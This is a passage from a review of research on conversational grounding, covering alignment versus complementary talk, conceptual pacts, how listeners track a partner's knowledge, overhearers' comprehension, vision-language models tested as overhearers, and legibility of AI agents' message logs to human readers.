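Rothwell, Shalin and Romigh (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Human-Human Conversational Grounding Processes*, applied the method to a task that needs much richer talk. Two people in separate rooms saw the same overhead map with 12 numbered buildings. Each also had street-level photographs of six buildings, taken from different points of view, and they had to match every photograph to a number. A trial ended only when every answer was correct, so faster pairs were more successful. Five pairs did eight trials each.

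The table gives the adjusted R² for each way of scoring. This is roughly the proportion of the variation in success that the measures explain, with a penalty for using more measures. It can fall below zero when the measures explain less than expected by chance.

| | Alignment between partners | Whole conversation (synergy) | One speaker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch: words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
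| Odd patch: pitch of the voice | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Odd patch: rhythm of speech and pauses | −0.12 | 0.31 | −0.11 |
| Odd patch: all three together | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.34 |
| Buildings: three letters at a time | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Buildings: word by word | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The synergy score did better in every row except pitch, where the two tied. In the perceptual task, the pairs who did best tended to have more varied repetition in their words and pitch. Fusaroli and Tylén suggest that good pairs adjusted their stock phrases to the difficulty of each decision. In one such pair, both partners at first said several times how unsure they were before choosing. By the later trials, one could say he had seen only a blink and they should take his partner's answer, and his partner just said "yes".

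These figures are less decisive than they look, partly because sixteen pairs is a small sample for estimating the effects of several measures at once. Fusaroli and Tylén also used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors from all 18 measures, which yielded three synergy measures with an adjusted R² of 0.92. But there are 816 ways to choose three measures from 18, and adjusted R² doesn't correct for searching among them. Unlike Reitter and Moore, they didn't test their predictions on conversations left out of the analysis.

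The synergy score also includes much of what the alignment score counts. If A says "left corner" and B repeats it, the repetition also appears in the grid for the whole conversation, along with everything each speaker repeats from their own earlier turns, so it isn't surprising that adding the alignment measures didn't improve the predictions. The higher score shows that the whole conversation contains more information about success than the matches between partners do, but not how much of this information comes from complementary turns.

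Rothwell and colleagues found that a speaker's repetition of their own words predicted success much better than alignment did. Their models left out the length of the conversation. Slow pairs usually talk more, and long repeats are more likely in a longer transcript. The synergy score may partly reflect length, because it uses everything both partners said.

Rothwell and colleagues checked whether their results came from differences between the five pairs. After they removed these differences, the synergy measures still explained another 30 per cent of the variation in completion times, while the alignment measures explained 4 per cent, which could easily be chance. They also counted words that express agreement, such as "OK", and certainty, such as "always". Pairs that used more of these words finished faster, but the counts did not improve predictions once the synergy measures were in the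 model. They conclude that the synergy score partly reflects deliberate work to establish understanding, as in Clark's account. If so, the result favours coordination over simple matching, but does not show that the coordination takes the form of routines.

### How much would people match by chance?

Two speakers of the same language will share many words and structures even if they have never spoken to each other. To show that partners influence each other, a researcher therefore needs to know how much they would have matched anyway.

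Fusaroli and Tylén compared each conversation with a randomly shuffled version of itself. The real conversations had longer and more varied repeated sequences, but shuffling also breaks up common phrases like "I don't know", which any two speakers might use. They considered combining speakers from different pairs instead, but rejected this because the replacement turns would differ in length and upset the timing.

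In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) studied two collections of everyday British speech, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people. For each turn, they measured how much of its grammar also appeared in the other person's previous five turns. They then kept one person's turns in order and replaced the partner's with turns picked at random from elsewhere in the collection, so any similarity that remained could not have come from the interaction.

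Partners who repeat each other's words tend to repeat some of the grammar too, so Healey and colleagues adjusted for shared words. After this adjustment, people's next turns matched their partner's grammar less than the random turns did, by 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (an exact repeat). This difference mostly disappeared over the following turns, whereas priming should produce the most repetition right after a structure and less later. People didn't repeat their own structures more than chance either.

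People diverge partly because they use each other's words to do something new. When one speaker mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary, the other replied, "Oh bugger Eileen!" Repeating the name made the reply relevant, but the speaker needed a different sentence to respond. Participants in the laboratory experiments on priming had little chance to respond like this, because they could only describe a picture or ask their partner to repeat something.

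Pickering and Garrod could object that adjusting for shared words may remove part of the effect, since Branigan and colleagues found stronger priming when the verb was the same. But Branigan and colleagues also found some priming with different verbs, which should have left some repetition above chance. The study by Healey and colleagues is good evidence against a general tendency to copy grammar in everyday talk. It doesn't show whether the people who copied less understood each other better, because it didn't measure success.

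### Agreeing on who does what

Partners have to coordinate their actions as well as their names for things. Mills cites a 2018 study by Knutsen and colleagues which found that, even in the tangram task, 30 per cent of expressions were about procedure, such as who should act and when.

Mills (2011), in *The emergence of procedural conventions in dialogue*, studied how pairs coordinate procedure, using a task in which naming the items could hardly cause trouble. Two people communicating by text chat each saw part of a list of words, and together they had to select all the words in alphabetical order. Each could select only the words on the other's screen, and neither could see the other's selections. One person with the whole list would have found this trivial. Early in the experiment, one pair failed once to select "AAAA", "BBBB" and "CCCC" in order, restarted, and needed another 44 turns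 to finish.

Mills divided 24 students into six groups of four. For six rounds, each student worked alternately with two other members of the group. In the seventh round, half worked with the remaining member of their own group and half with someone from another group. The program gave everyone a new name each round, so nobody knew about the groups. Students with a partner from their own group got 88 per cent of their answers right, compared with 51 per cent for the others. In the three rounds before the switch, the two sets had scored 75 and 73 per cent.

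The transcripts suggest why. In one pair, a student typed "AAA" to tell her partner that she had just selected the word and it was his turn. In another, a student typed "AAA" to say that he was about to select it. Copying each other's words would not help a student from one of these pairs work with a student from the other, because both would type "AAA" but disagree about whether the word had been selected.

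Mills's experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations with task success, because he controlled who worked with whom, but only 12 pairs took part in the last round. Pickering and Garrod could also argue that the result supports their theory, because students who know the same routine have similar situation models. That reading is fair, and it means Mills's result counts only against the idea that matching words is enough to align people's understanding of a task. But if alignment includes any shared knowledge of who does what, their theory no longer conflicts with the synergy view on this point.

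*Dialogue in joint activity* (Mills, 2014) draws on a series of maze experiments to argue that partners often repeat only part of what the other has said, and that their turns become more different and complementary over time. It treats repetition as a special case of complementarity. The callers who repeated telephone numbers to directory enquiries fit this description.

### Chatting, finding a route and building a car

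The amount of matching may depend on what people are doing. Healey and colleagues report that an earlier study by Reitter and colleagues found that speakers repeated grammatical structures more often than chance would predict in the Map Task, but less often than chance in telephone conversations. The two settings involved different people, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

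Dideriksen, Fusaroli and colleagues (2019), in *Contextualizing Conversational Strategies*, had 39 pairs chat freely, do a version of the Map Task and a task where they sorted pictures of aliens into categories, and then chat again. Each conversation lasted about ten minutes.

People asked for repairs in 5.4 per cent of utterances during the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent during the chats. Their requests during the tasks were also more likely to be specific, such as "did you say Monday?" instead of "what?" Backchannels, such as "uh-huh", made up 33.4 per cent of utterances in the chats but only 19 per cent in the tasks. *Measures and mechanisms of common ground* (Fusaroli, Tylén and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the opposite, with more backchannels in task conversations.

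Both studies found less matching of words and grammar during tasks. The difference was small in the 2019 experiment, where the researchers estimated that about 55 per cent of turns in the chats shared a word with the turn before, compared with just over 51 per cent in the tasks. When people reused each other's words during the tasks, they reused more at once than in the chats. The researchers did not compare these figures with what would be expected by chance.

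*Quantifying the interplay of conversational devices in building mutual understanding* (Dideriksen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, found that pairs whose language was more complementary did better across the two tasks. Dideriksen and colleagues treated lower similarity in wording and meaning as part of the evidence for complementarity. If low similarity had meant that two people were talking past each other, they should have done worse.

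People can also work together well without moving alike. Wallot, Mitkidis and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Synchrony*, asked 37 pairs to build Lego cars that looked good and would roll a long way from a ramp. The partners worked together freely in one session, took turns in another, and in two more, one designed the car while the other assisted. Wrist sensors recorded how similarly they moved at each moment. Movements were more synchronised when the instructions gave pairs less freedom in how to work together, but lower synchrony was associated with better cars.

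This evidence is only about hand movements, and two people attaching different parts may have exactly the same plan in mind. But it suggests that researchers who study simple joint movements, such as rocking in chairs side by side, could overestimate the value of synchrony for harder tasks.

Miao, Dale and Galati (2023), in *(Mis)align*, showed how a task could produce either pattern. They simulated pairs of agents whose behaviour at each step is a single number that depends on what both agents have just done, with some decay and random noise. The task sets whether each agent's influence on itself and on its partner is active (1), absent (0) or inhibitory (−1). Suppose one agent starts at 1 and the other at 0. If every influence is active, their next values are 0.9 and 1, ignoring the noise, so they behave much alike. If each agent continues its own behaviour but inhibits its partner's, the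 values are 0.9 and −1, so they do opposite things.

Miao and colleagues simulated 8,100 conversations, covering all 81 combinations of influences, and found that the combination robustly predicted how the agents behaved. Neither agent has to represent what the other is thinking or decide whether to match the other. The simulation doesn't include task success, so it offers an explanation for the different patterns but doesn't show when each one works.

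### When matching should help

The human results suggest that matching is most useful when partners must compare or identify things but don't yet share a way of talking about them. Two people can't easily tell who is surer until they express confidence in similar terms. Once they have a common language, further matching seems to matter less than a good routine, particularly when each has information or a job that the other lacks. Fusaroli and Tylén propose a similar sequence, in which alignment helps a pair establish common ground and routines and then becomes less important. They did not test this directly, because they scored each pair's trials as a whole.

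An experiment could separate the effects of matching language and sharing a routine by extending Mills's design to the perceptual task. Some groups would learn to report their confidence in words and others on a numerical scale. Half of the groups using each scale would learn a routine in which both partners report and the surer one decides, and the other half would learn one in which one partner reports and the other decides. The researchers would then pair people from different groups, so that some partners shared only a scale, some only a routine, some both and some neither. Different scales should cause more mistakes than different routines if matching language matters more, and fewer if the synergy view is right. The result could depend on how different the scales and routines were, so the researchers would need to try several of each. They could also test whether different scales caused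 fewer mistakes as partners got used to working together.

Artificial agents that share beliefs should therefore benefit from using the same terms and the same confidence scale, especially when they first work together. Making their messages more alike than that should help little, and could make them less successful when they have different information or different jobs.

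## Do speakers keep track of what each partner knows?

Mills's students could not adjust for a new partner's routine, because they didn't know that the partner had learned a different one. People usually know who they are talking to, and could consider what that person has seen and heard. Clark thinks they do so routinely, whereas Pickering and Garrod thought they seldom need to. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues proposed that people start from their own point of view and use common ground afterwards, to correct mistakes. The accounts disagree about when people begin to consider what their partner knows, so much of the evidence consists of timings in fractions of a second.

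### Keeping and breaking a pact

Susan Brennan and Clark introduced the idea of a conceptual pact in 1996. *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension* (Kronmüller and Barr, 2015) describes their main result. A speaker who has to distinguish a sports car from a station wagon will call it "the sportscar". Once the station wagon is gone, "the car" would be enough, but Brennan and Clark found that speakers tended to keep saying "the sportscar" to the same partner. They were less likely to keep the name with a new partner. Priming explains why a speaker repeats a name she has just used, but on its own it predicts that she will repeat it to any partner.

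Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested what listeners expect from different speakers. Two assistants took turns giving a listener instructions, and each left the room while the other spoke, so the listener had no reason to think that either knew the other's names for objects. One assistant established a name for an odd object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Later, either she or the other assistant referred to it again, using the same name or a new one, "the silver pipe". Listeners found the object equally quickly when they heard the old name, whoever used it. When they heard the new name, they took about 286 milliseconds longer if it came from the assistant who had used the old one. A speaker who changes her own name for an object may well mean a different object, but the other assistant had no earlier name to keep to.

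However, the assistants knew when they were breaking their own pact and may have sounded less sure. The experiment also had only 24 listeners and eight objects. Matthews, Lieven and Tomasello found a similar pattern in 2010 with children aged three to five, who were most confused when the same adult changed the name. But they often protested at a new name even when it came from an adult who had never heard the old one.

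### Starting from one's own point of view

In an experiment that Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, a listener followed a director's instructions to move objects around a set of shelves. Some compartments were open only on the listener's side, so the director couldn't see into them. In one arrangement the listener could see three candles, the smallest of which was in one of these hidden compartments. When the director asked for "the small candle", he meant the smaller of the two he could see. Listeners often looked at the hidden candle first and sometimes reached for it, although they knew he couldn't see it. If they had considered only objects in common ground, the hidden candle would not have distracted them.

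William Horton and Keysar had reported a comparable result for speakers in 1996. Speakers described a shape, such as a circle, that appeared beside a larger one. Calling it "small" helps only a listener who can also see the larger circle. Speakers who could take their time used words like "small" more when the listener could see both circles than when only the speaker could see the larger one. Under time pressure this difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan from their own point of view and revise the plan if they have time.

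Dale Barr and Keysar adapted the sportscar experiment for listeners in 2002. A woman's voice called one picture "the sportscar" and another "the carnation" while other cars and flowers were also shown, so the specific names were needed to tell them apart. Later the two pictures appeared without the other cars and flowers, and a voice said "car". Listeners tended to look at the carnation, as though they still expected the specific names and took "car" for the start of "carnation". They did this just as much when the speaker was a man who had just arrived and did not know the earlier names.

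Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell replied in 2003 that Keysar's candle experiment was a poor test of early effects, because the hidden candle fitted the words "the small candle" better than the intended one. In their own experiment, two objects fitted the description equally well, but only the listener knew about one of them. From the earliest moments, listeners favoured the object both people knew about, though the private one still distracted them. They see common ground as one of several cues a listener weighs together from the start.

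The same listener could produce both results. Suppose the words alone favour the hidden candle by four to one, and the listener gives the director's viewpoint enough weight to favour the visible candle by three to one. The odds on the visible candle are then 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, so she will look more at the hidden one. If both objects fit the words equally well, the odds are 3 and she will look mostly at the visible one. The calculation doesn't explain why the weight should be as low as three to one. The listener knows that the director can't see the hidden candle, and if she made full use of that knowledge she would rule it out.

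### When the partner begins to matter

Kronmüller and Barr proposed in 2007 that listeners first assume that a new name must refer to a new thing, whoever is speaking, and then recover if they remember that this speaker never heard the old name. In their experiments, listeners heard recorded descriptions of unusual objects. From about 300 milliseconds after a description began, they looked more at the right object when the description used its old name than when it used a new one, regardless of the speaker. In the simpler of the two experiments, they began to allow for a new speaker only at about 900 milliseconds. When they also had to hold a string of digits in memory, as they did half the time, the early effect remained, but they did not allow for a new speaker until after 2,400 milliseconds.

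Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialog*, argued that partner effects need not come late. They objected to recorded speech because nobody can ground a name with a recording, and they reanalysed the data from Metzing and Brennan's experiment, where the speakers were live. Listeners adjusted to a new speaker between 600 and 900 milliseconds, earlier than in the recorded versions. But the same data also show an effect of old against new names between 300 and 600 milliseconds, regardless of the speaker. Brennan and Hanna discounted this effect because listeners were not yet looking at the right object more than at the others.

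To settle the timing, Kronmüller and Barr combined ten experimental datasets, including Metzing and Brennan's. They measured how much more likely listeners were to be looking at the right object than at another one, and found three effects.

| Effect | When it appeared | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Old names were easier than new ones, averaging over speakers | from 200 ms, reliable by 400 ms | grew until the analysis ended at about 1,500 ms |
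| An old name was easier from the speaker who had introduced it | from 200 ms, with a peak at 450 ms | faded by 700 ms |
| A new name was easier from a new speaker | after 700 ms, reliable by 800 ms | persisted |

When researchers analysed the ten datasets separately, only five showed a significant early advantage for the original speaker, and Barr's work with Keysar had suggested that there was none. But eight of the ten showed a rise between 200 and 450 milliseconds, which would be unlikely if the effect did not exist.

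Kronmüller and Barr also estimated how much of the benefit of an old name depends on the partner. Write S for the advantage of an old name over a new one when the original speaker uses both, and N for the same advantage with a new speaker. Their index is

2S / (S + N) − 1.

The index is 0 if the speaker makes no difference and 1 if the advantage exists only with the original speaker. If S is 0.3 and N is 0.1, the average advantage is 0.2, half of which would occur whoever was speaking, so the index is 0.5. The index averaged 0.55 across the datasets, so a little under half of the effect did not depend on the partner. That average comes mostly from odd objects without ordinary names, where earlier names have an unusually large influence, and it could be quite different for everyday talk.

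### Memory cues

An early partner effect that fades is hard to reconcile with either view of how listeners use common ground. If people consult common ground only to correct mistakes, the effect should not come early. Kronmüller and Guerra (2020) point out in *Processing Speaker-Specific Information in Two Stages During the Interpretation of Referential Precedents* that it should not fade if listeners weigh all the cues together, because the name and the speaker both favour the same object and the advantage should build until the listener settles on it. They propose two processes. The speaker's voice or face quickly brings back what the listener has heard that person say, and if the words remain ambiguous, the listener then reasons more slowly about what the speaker knows. In their experiment the words alone could not identify the object, and the speaker's identity affected where listeners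 looked at two distinct times.

Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, had already argued that much of what looks like common ground is ordinary memory. Clark and Marshall had suggested that people keep a "reference diary" of events that records who was there. Horton and Gerrig imagine Beth telling her friends Alan, Claire, David and Evan that she is quitting her job. To make a proper diary entry, Evan would have to make sure that the other three had each heard and understood her. More likely he just remembers that Alan looked shocked and David laughed. When he next meets Alan, seeing him reminds Evan of the announcement, and he can mention it without explaining. He has no such memory of Claire, so he may tell her the news as if she hadn't been there. The theory therefore accounts for people's mistakes as well as their successes.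 Horton and Gerrig allow that people sometimes do record who knows what, for instance when a friend tells them a secret.

Memory of this kind can explain the sportscar result without any beliefs about what a partner knows, because only the old partner is a reminder of "the sportscar." Horton and Slaten tested the idea in 2012 with recorded speakers and pairs of similar tangrams, such as two that looked like cats. When one speaker had described one cat and another speaker had described the other, listeners who later heard "the cat with the very long tail" looked at the right cat sooner if the voice belonged to the speaker who had described it before.

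Shintel and Keysar tried in 2007 to separate knowing a speaker's habits from sharing common ground with her. Some listeners watched a video of the speaker naming objects while she watched it with them. Others watched it alone, so she didn't know they had heard the names she used. Both groups were slower when she later used different names, by about the same amount. They seem to have expected her to be consistent because they had heard her use a name, whether or not she knew they had. But this experiment had 36 listeners, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

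Speakers sometimes respond to what a partner has taken in. In *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, speakers learned names for cartoon monsters along with two partners and then described the monsters to each of them. If one partner had been inattentive during the learning, speakers gave that partner fuller descriptions. Both partners had been in the room, so a simple association between person and name can't explain the difference, although a memory of the partner's inattention might. When the inattention came earlier, during an unrelated task, speakers said more to both partners.

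A speaker may need to remember very little about each partner. Galati and Brennan (2010) had people tell the same story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. The speakers left out more events and details when the listener had heard the story before, and they pronounced the same words less clearly. Galati and Brennan suggest that a "one-bit" model, which records only whether this listener has heard the story, would be enough.

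Speakers must also use what they remember about a partner when they choose their words. Horton and Gerrig distinguish judging whether a partner knows about something from working out how to refer to it. A speaker who mentions "Jessica" may get the reply "Who is Jessica?" if she has misjudged what her partner knows, or "Which Jessica?" if he knows two. Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers knew that the listener couldn't see the larger circle, but they probably had difficulty using this knowledge quickly enough to change what they said.

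A familiar partner has an early effect, probably through memory. Working out what a partner does *not* know is slower, and people do it less when they are hurried or preoccupied. These findings rule out both the claim that people confine themselves to common ground and the claim that they consider the partner only as a late correction. Clark is largely right about how people adapt over the course of a conversation, but Keysar's account better describes how they handle a single phrase that conflicts with their own view. Keysar's account may also help explain why speakers overestimate how well others understand them.

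### One model or many

People also adjust to strangers, with whom they have no past conversations to draw on. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, propose that a person's model of a partner has three parts: who the partner is, which determines what they are likely to say; how reliably their words match what they mean; and how much they know. Listeners use this model to find the message that best explains the speaker's words. Speakers use it to choose words from which the listener will recover the message without too much effort.

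One of Wu and Cai's examples is the sentence "the mother gave the candle the daughter". It literally means that the candle receives the daughter, but the speaker may have left out "to". Suppose the sensible meaning is 50 times as likely as the literal one beforehand, and that a native speaker who intends it drops the "to" 1 per cent of the time. If a speaker who meant the literal version would almost certainly use these words, the odds in favour of the sensible meaning are about 50 × 0.01, or 1 to 2. For a speaker who drops the "to" 10 per cent of the time, they are about 5 to 1. Wu and Cai cite a 2017 experiment in which listeners chose the sensible meaning more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent.

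Wu and Cai also cite evidence that listeners can switch between partner models. British listeners are more likely to take "bonnet" to mean part of a car when the speaker is British and a hat when the speaker is American, even if several speakers take turns in random order. But this evidence mostly concerns kinds of people, such as children or Americans, so it doesn't show that listeners keep a detailed record of each individual. Wu and Cai have yet to test the predictions specific to their model.

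The designer of an artificial agent has to choose between giving it one model of "agents like me" and giving it a separate model of each partner. Friston and Frith's identical songbirds needed only one model. But an agent that interpreted every message as if it had sent the message itself would make the listeners' mistake with the hidden candle whenever it could see something that the sender couldn't. Separate models avoid this, but in Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, agents that learned only about individual partners had to start from scratch with each new one.

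Human memory limits are a weak reason to choose the single model for an agent. An agent with four partners and 1,000 facts could record which partner had received which fact in 4,000 bits (500 bytes) and check the record before every message. Knowing what each partner understood is harder, because the record only covers what the agent sent, and partners may be inattentive, as some were in the Vanderbilt experiment.

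A partner can be "like me" in how it models the world but not in what it has observed. Friston and colleagues' lookouts had the same generative model but saw different parts of the horizon. Such agents could share one general model as long as each kept track of what the others had observed or been sent. Agents from different developers may also differ in what they mean by a term and how reliable they are, so they would do better with Hawkins and colleagues' compromise, a general model that each agent adjusts for each partner.

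## Can outsiders understand what partners have worked out between them?

If speakers adapt what they say to one partner, other people may find it harder to follow. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote a tangram game in which a pair took 54 words to identify a figure in the first round but only four in the sixth, when the director just called it "stair climber". A person who walked in during the sixth round would have had very little information for identifying the figure.

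Clark distinguished several kinds of outsider, as *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) explains. A side participant belongs to the conversation but is not speaking or being spoken to at that moment, while an overhearer has no part in it. Overhearers are bystanders if the speakers know they are there, and eavesdroppers if they listen secretly or at a later time.

### Hearing every word

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark compared matchers, who could talk to the director, with overhearers, who tried to arrange the same cards just by listening. Wang, Li and colleagues summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025). The matchers made almost no mistakes. Overhearers who listened from the beginning placed about 80 per cent of the cards correctly in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth.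 Those who started listening in the third round placed only 68 to 73 per cent correctly, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

The overhearers who listened from the beginning heard everything the matchers heard, but they had difficulty because the director moved on once the matcher understood, even if the overhearers didn't. Suppose a director's first description of a figure is enough for 80 per cent of listeners, and a second would be enough for 80 per cent of the rest. A matcher who asks for a second description whenever he is lost will be right 96 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). An overhearer who is lost gets a second description only if the matcher is lost too. If each gets lost independently of the other, the overhearer will be right about 83 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

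People who joined late also lacked the history behind the short names. That probably explains most of their extra errors, although they had less practice with the figures too. Overhearers may also retain less of the history they do hear. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that, after a brief delay, overhearers recalled less of a conversation than participants did and were less accurate about who had said what.

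### Missing history and having no voice

An overhearer can therefore go wrong because he missed what the partners said earlier or because he can't tell them that he is confused. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment helps separate these causes. A director played six rounds of the tangram game with one matcher and then six more with a second. During the first six rounds, the second matcher was in one of four places. Some sat silently beside the director and could see her figures. Others watched the figures and listened over a video link from the next room, and the director knew this. A third group sat two metres behind her, where they could hear everything but couldn't see the figures. The rest did an unrelated task in another room.

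The table shows what happened when the director changed partners. The last column gives the share of figures that she introduced as if her partner already knew them, with a phrase like "the stair climber" instead of "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs".

| Where the second matcher had been | Last round with first matcher | First round with second matcher | Director's words per figure, second matcher | Introduced as familiar |
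|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director | 44 s | 70 s | 15 | 86% |
| Watching by video | 55 s | 128 s | 23 | 50% |
| In the room, figures hidden | 50 s | 217 s | 46 | 18% |
| Doing something else | 48 s | 196 s | 30 | 10% |

Matchers who had heard six rounds of descriptions without seeing the figures were no faster than newcomers who had heard nothing, and directors used more words with them. Matchers who had watched by video also knew which figure each description referred to, and they were more than a minute faster than the newcomers.

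The matchers who had been beside the director had the same information as those who had watched by video, and had been just as silent, but they were almost a minute faster still. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that a speaker treats silence as a sign of understanding only when it comes from someone she regards as part of the conversation. All of the directors used a familiar phrase for the first figure they described to a former side participant, before he had shown that he knew any of these phrases. But the director could see his face during the earlier rounds, so a puzzled look might have prompted her to explain. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of being a participant from the effect of being able to signal confusion in this limited way. The groups also came from different universities, the video group from Wesleyan and the others from Stanford.

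All the second matchers could talk once their own turn came, and their 2.3 per cent error rate did not differ reliably between the groups. Missing history added about two and a half minutes to the complete newcomers' first round, but by the sixth round all four groups took between 38 and 49 seconds. Outsiders who can speak can apparently make up for missing history by taking more time. Schober and Clark's overhearers could hear the whole history and still make mistakes, because they couldn't ask questions.

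### Concealing a meaning from a listener

Partners can deliberately hide what they mean from an overhearer. In 1987, Clark and Edward Schaefer studied pairs who tried to refer to things without letting a listener work out what they meant. The pairs relied on what Clark and Schaefer called private keys, pieces of information that both partners have and expect the listener to lack, such as a shared experience. Such a reference can be in plain English, so the listener may understand every word and still not know what the speaker is talking about.

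In ordinary talk, however, partners who explain things to each other also explain them to anyone in earshot. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) describes a 1999 study in which Jean Fox Tree found that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue. Her result is compatible with Schober and Clark's, because they compared overhearers with matchers, while she compared overhearers of dialogue with overhearers of monologue. In the calculation above, the matcher's questions raised the overhearer's chance of being right from 80 to 83 per cent.

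Fox Tree suggested two reasons for the advantage. Two people may offer two ways of seeing a figure, such as a chicken and an ice skater, and an overhearer needs only one that works for him. Dialogue also contains more discourse markers, words such as "oh" and "well" that show how one remark relates to another. Catchpole replicated the study and tested these ideas with different versions of the recordings, including one with only half of the dialogue and another without discourse markers. She wanted to know whether overhearers benefit from hearing the matcher's responses or from how those responses change what the director says. She also varied how similar the figures were. Overall, she concluded that more interaction makes communication more successful for everyone, including overhearers.

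The same arithmetic suggests why figures that look alike are a useful test. If each description is enough for only half of the people who still need one, the matcher will be right 75 per cent of the time and the overhearer 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for either if nobody had asked anything. The matcher's questions therefore help both more when the figures are hard to tell apart, but they still help the matcher more than the overhearer.

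Overhearers also use very brief responses. In *Addressee Backchannels Influence Overhearers' Comprehension of Dialogue*, Tolins and Fox Tree (2014) edited recordings of students talking about bad roommates so that the listener said something like "really", something like "uh huh", or nothing. Other students listened and pressed a button when they heard a particular word. They took an average of 1,203 milliseconds when the word came after a response like "really", compared with 1,056 after one like "uh huh" and 1,012 after a pause.

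In a second experiment, Tolins and Fox Tree tested how quickly overhearers recognised a word from before the response. A surprised "really" made them faster if the speaker then went on with the story, but slower if she elaborated on what she had just said. If "really" had simply distracted them, it should have slowed them in both cases. The researchers conclude that overhearers take "really" as a sign that the speaker is about to explain herself, so they keep her last remark in mind to update it. They also cite a 1993 study by Bly in which overhearers noticed evasive answers that addressees missed, perhaps because addressees were too busy trying to make sense of them.

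### A newcomer with a different code

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, studied newcomers who already had their own private code. To study why company mergers fail, they used the names that pairs invent as a simple model of a company's culture. Each pair had the same 16 photographs of offices. One person, the manager, had to get the other, the employee, to pick out eight of them in the right order, and they swapped roles every round. Pairs earned more for finishing faster.

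One pair began by describing a photograph in detail, including the men's ties, the woman's hair and two computers that seemed to show graphs. After several rounds they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called it "guy hunching" or "woman sitting, smiling". Another pair named a picture "Uday Rao", because someone in it looked like a professor who taught them both. Outsiders who didn't know the professor would have struggled to tell which picture the name referred to, although the pair weren't trying to hide it.

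Over 20 rounds, the average time fell from 249 seconds to 48. The researchers then merged two pairs, and one manager described the photographs to her old partner and a newcomer from the other pair, both of whom could speak up. In the first round after the merger, the average time rose to 130 seconds. Newcomers took 146 seconds and old partners 114, so the old partners also lost time while the manager explained things they already knew. By the fourth round after the merger, both took about 80 seconds. Five other groups had three members from the start and were as quick as the pairs, so the size of the merged groups doesn't explain the delay.

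Before the merger, participants saw both pairs' times and predicted the average for the next ten rounds. Anyone left out of the merged group could win up to $10 for an accurate guess. The average prediction was 69 seconds, but the merged groups took 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too low. The pairs had been taking about 52 seconds in the last few rounds before the merger, so participants expected each round to take about 17 seconds longer, half the actual increase of 34.

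They also tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale, newcomers rated their previous manager's ability at 6.7 and their new manager's at 4.8. In one group, the manager's pair had called a photograph "coffee mugs" and the newcomer's had called it "cupboard in back". The newcomer found a likely picture and asked if there was a cupboard in the back. There was, but the manager, now annoyed, told her to look for the coffee mugs. They spent nearly a minute on that photograph. Asking questions helps less when the person answering won't look at the picture from the newcomer's point of view.

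Weber and Camerer speculate, but did not test, that someone with no code might learn the manager's names for the photographs faster than someone who already has one. The merged groups did better than beginners, but everyone in them had seen the photographs 20 times.

### Vision-language models as overhearers

Wang and colleagues gave Schober and Clark's task to seven vision-language models, AI models that take text and images as input. They used conversations recorded in 2001, in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of baskets and dogs, playing four rounds with each kind of picture. Nobody had published the recordings, so the models could not have learned them in training. The human matchers got every picture right.

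For each round, a model received a transcript and an image of 13 numbered pictures, three of which the director never described. It had to list the other ten in the director's order. Random guessing would get about 8 per cent right. The three strongest models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged between 46 and 77 per cent, depending on the round and the kind of picture. The models that anyone can download never averaged more than 43 per cent.

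The three strongest models appear to improve as they follow a pair from round to round, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike human overhearers, do not. When these three started from the first round, their accuracy rose reliably in five out of six cases, by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points per round. Schober and Clark's human overhearers improved from about 80 to about 90 per cent over four rounds, or just over three points per round. The models began with lower accuracy, and their gains were less consistent when they joined later.

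We also don't know how well people would do with these recordings, because no human overhearers took part, and baskets and dogs may be easier or harder to identify than tangrams. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

The researchers ran further tests with GPT-4o and the best downloadable model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to find out what limited their accuracy. When they supplied the first-round descriptions one at a time, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four cases. Part of the difficulty was evidently keeping track of a long conversation, not just recognising a dog or a basket. Supplying all four transcripts together lowered accuracy by 7 to 26 points in every round after the first.

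Telling the two models the right answers after each round did not significantly change their accuracy. The answers let them look back and see which picture each description referred to, which is the kind of information Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's video group had. The human pairs, by contrast, worked faster with that information.

### Reading the transcripts of AI agents

Someone who reads the messages that AI agents have sent each other is an eavesdropper in Clark's sense. She can reread the transcript as often as she likes, but that may not be enough. Schober and Clark's late overhearers could stop and restart the recordings, and they still did worst of all. If the agents have shortened their names for things during a long job, a reader who samples only the latest messages will have the same trouble. She should start at the beginning. The log should also record which file or object each name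 refers to, because otherwise she lacks that information, as did the people who sat in the room but couldn't see the figures.

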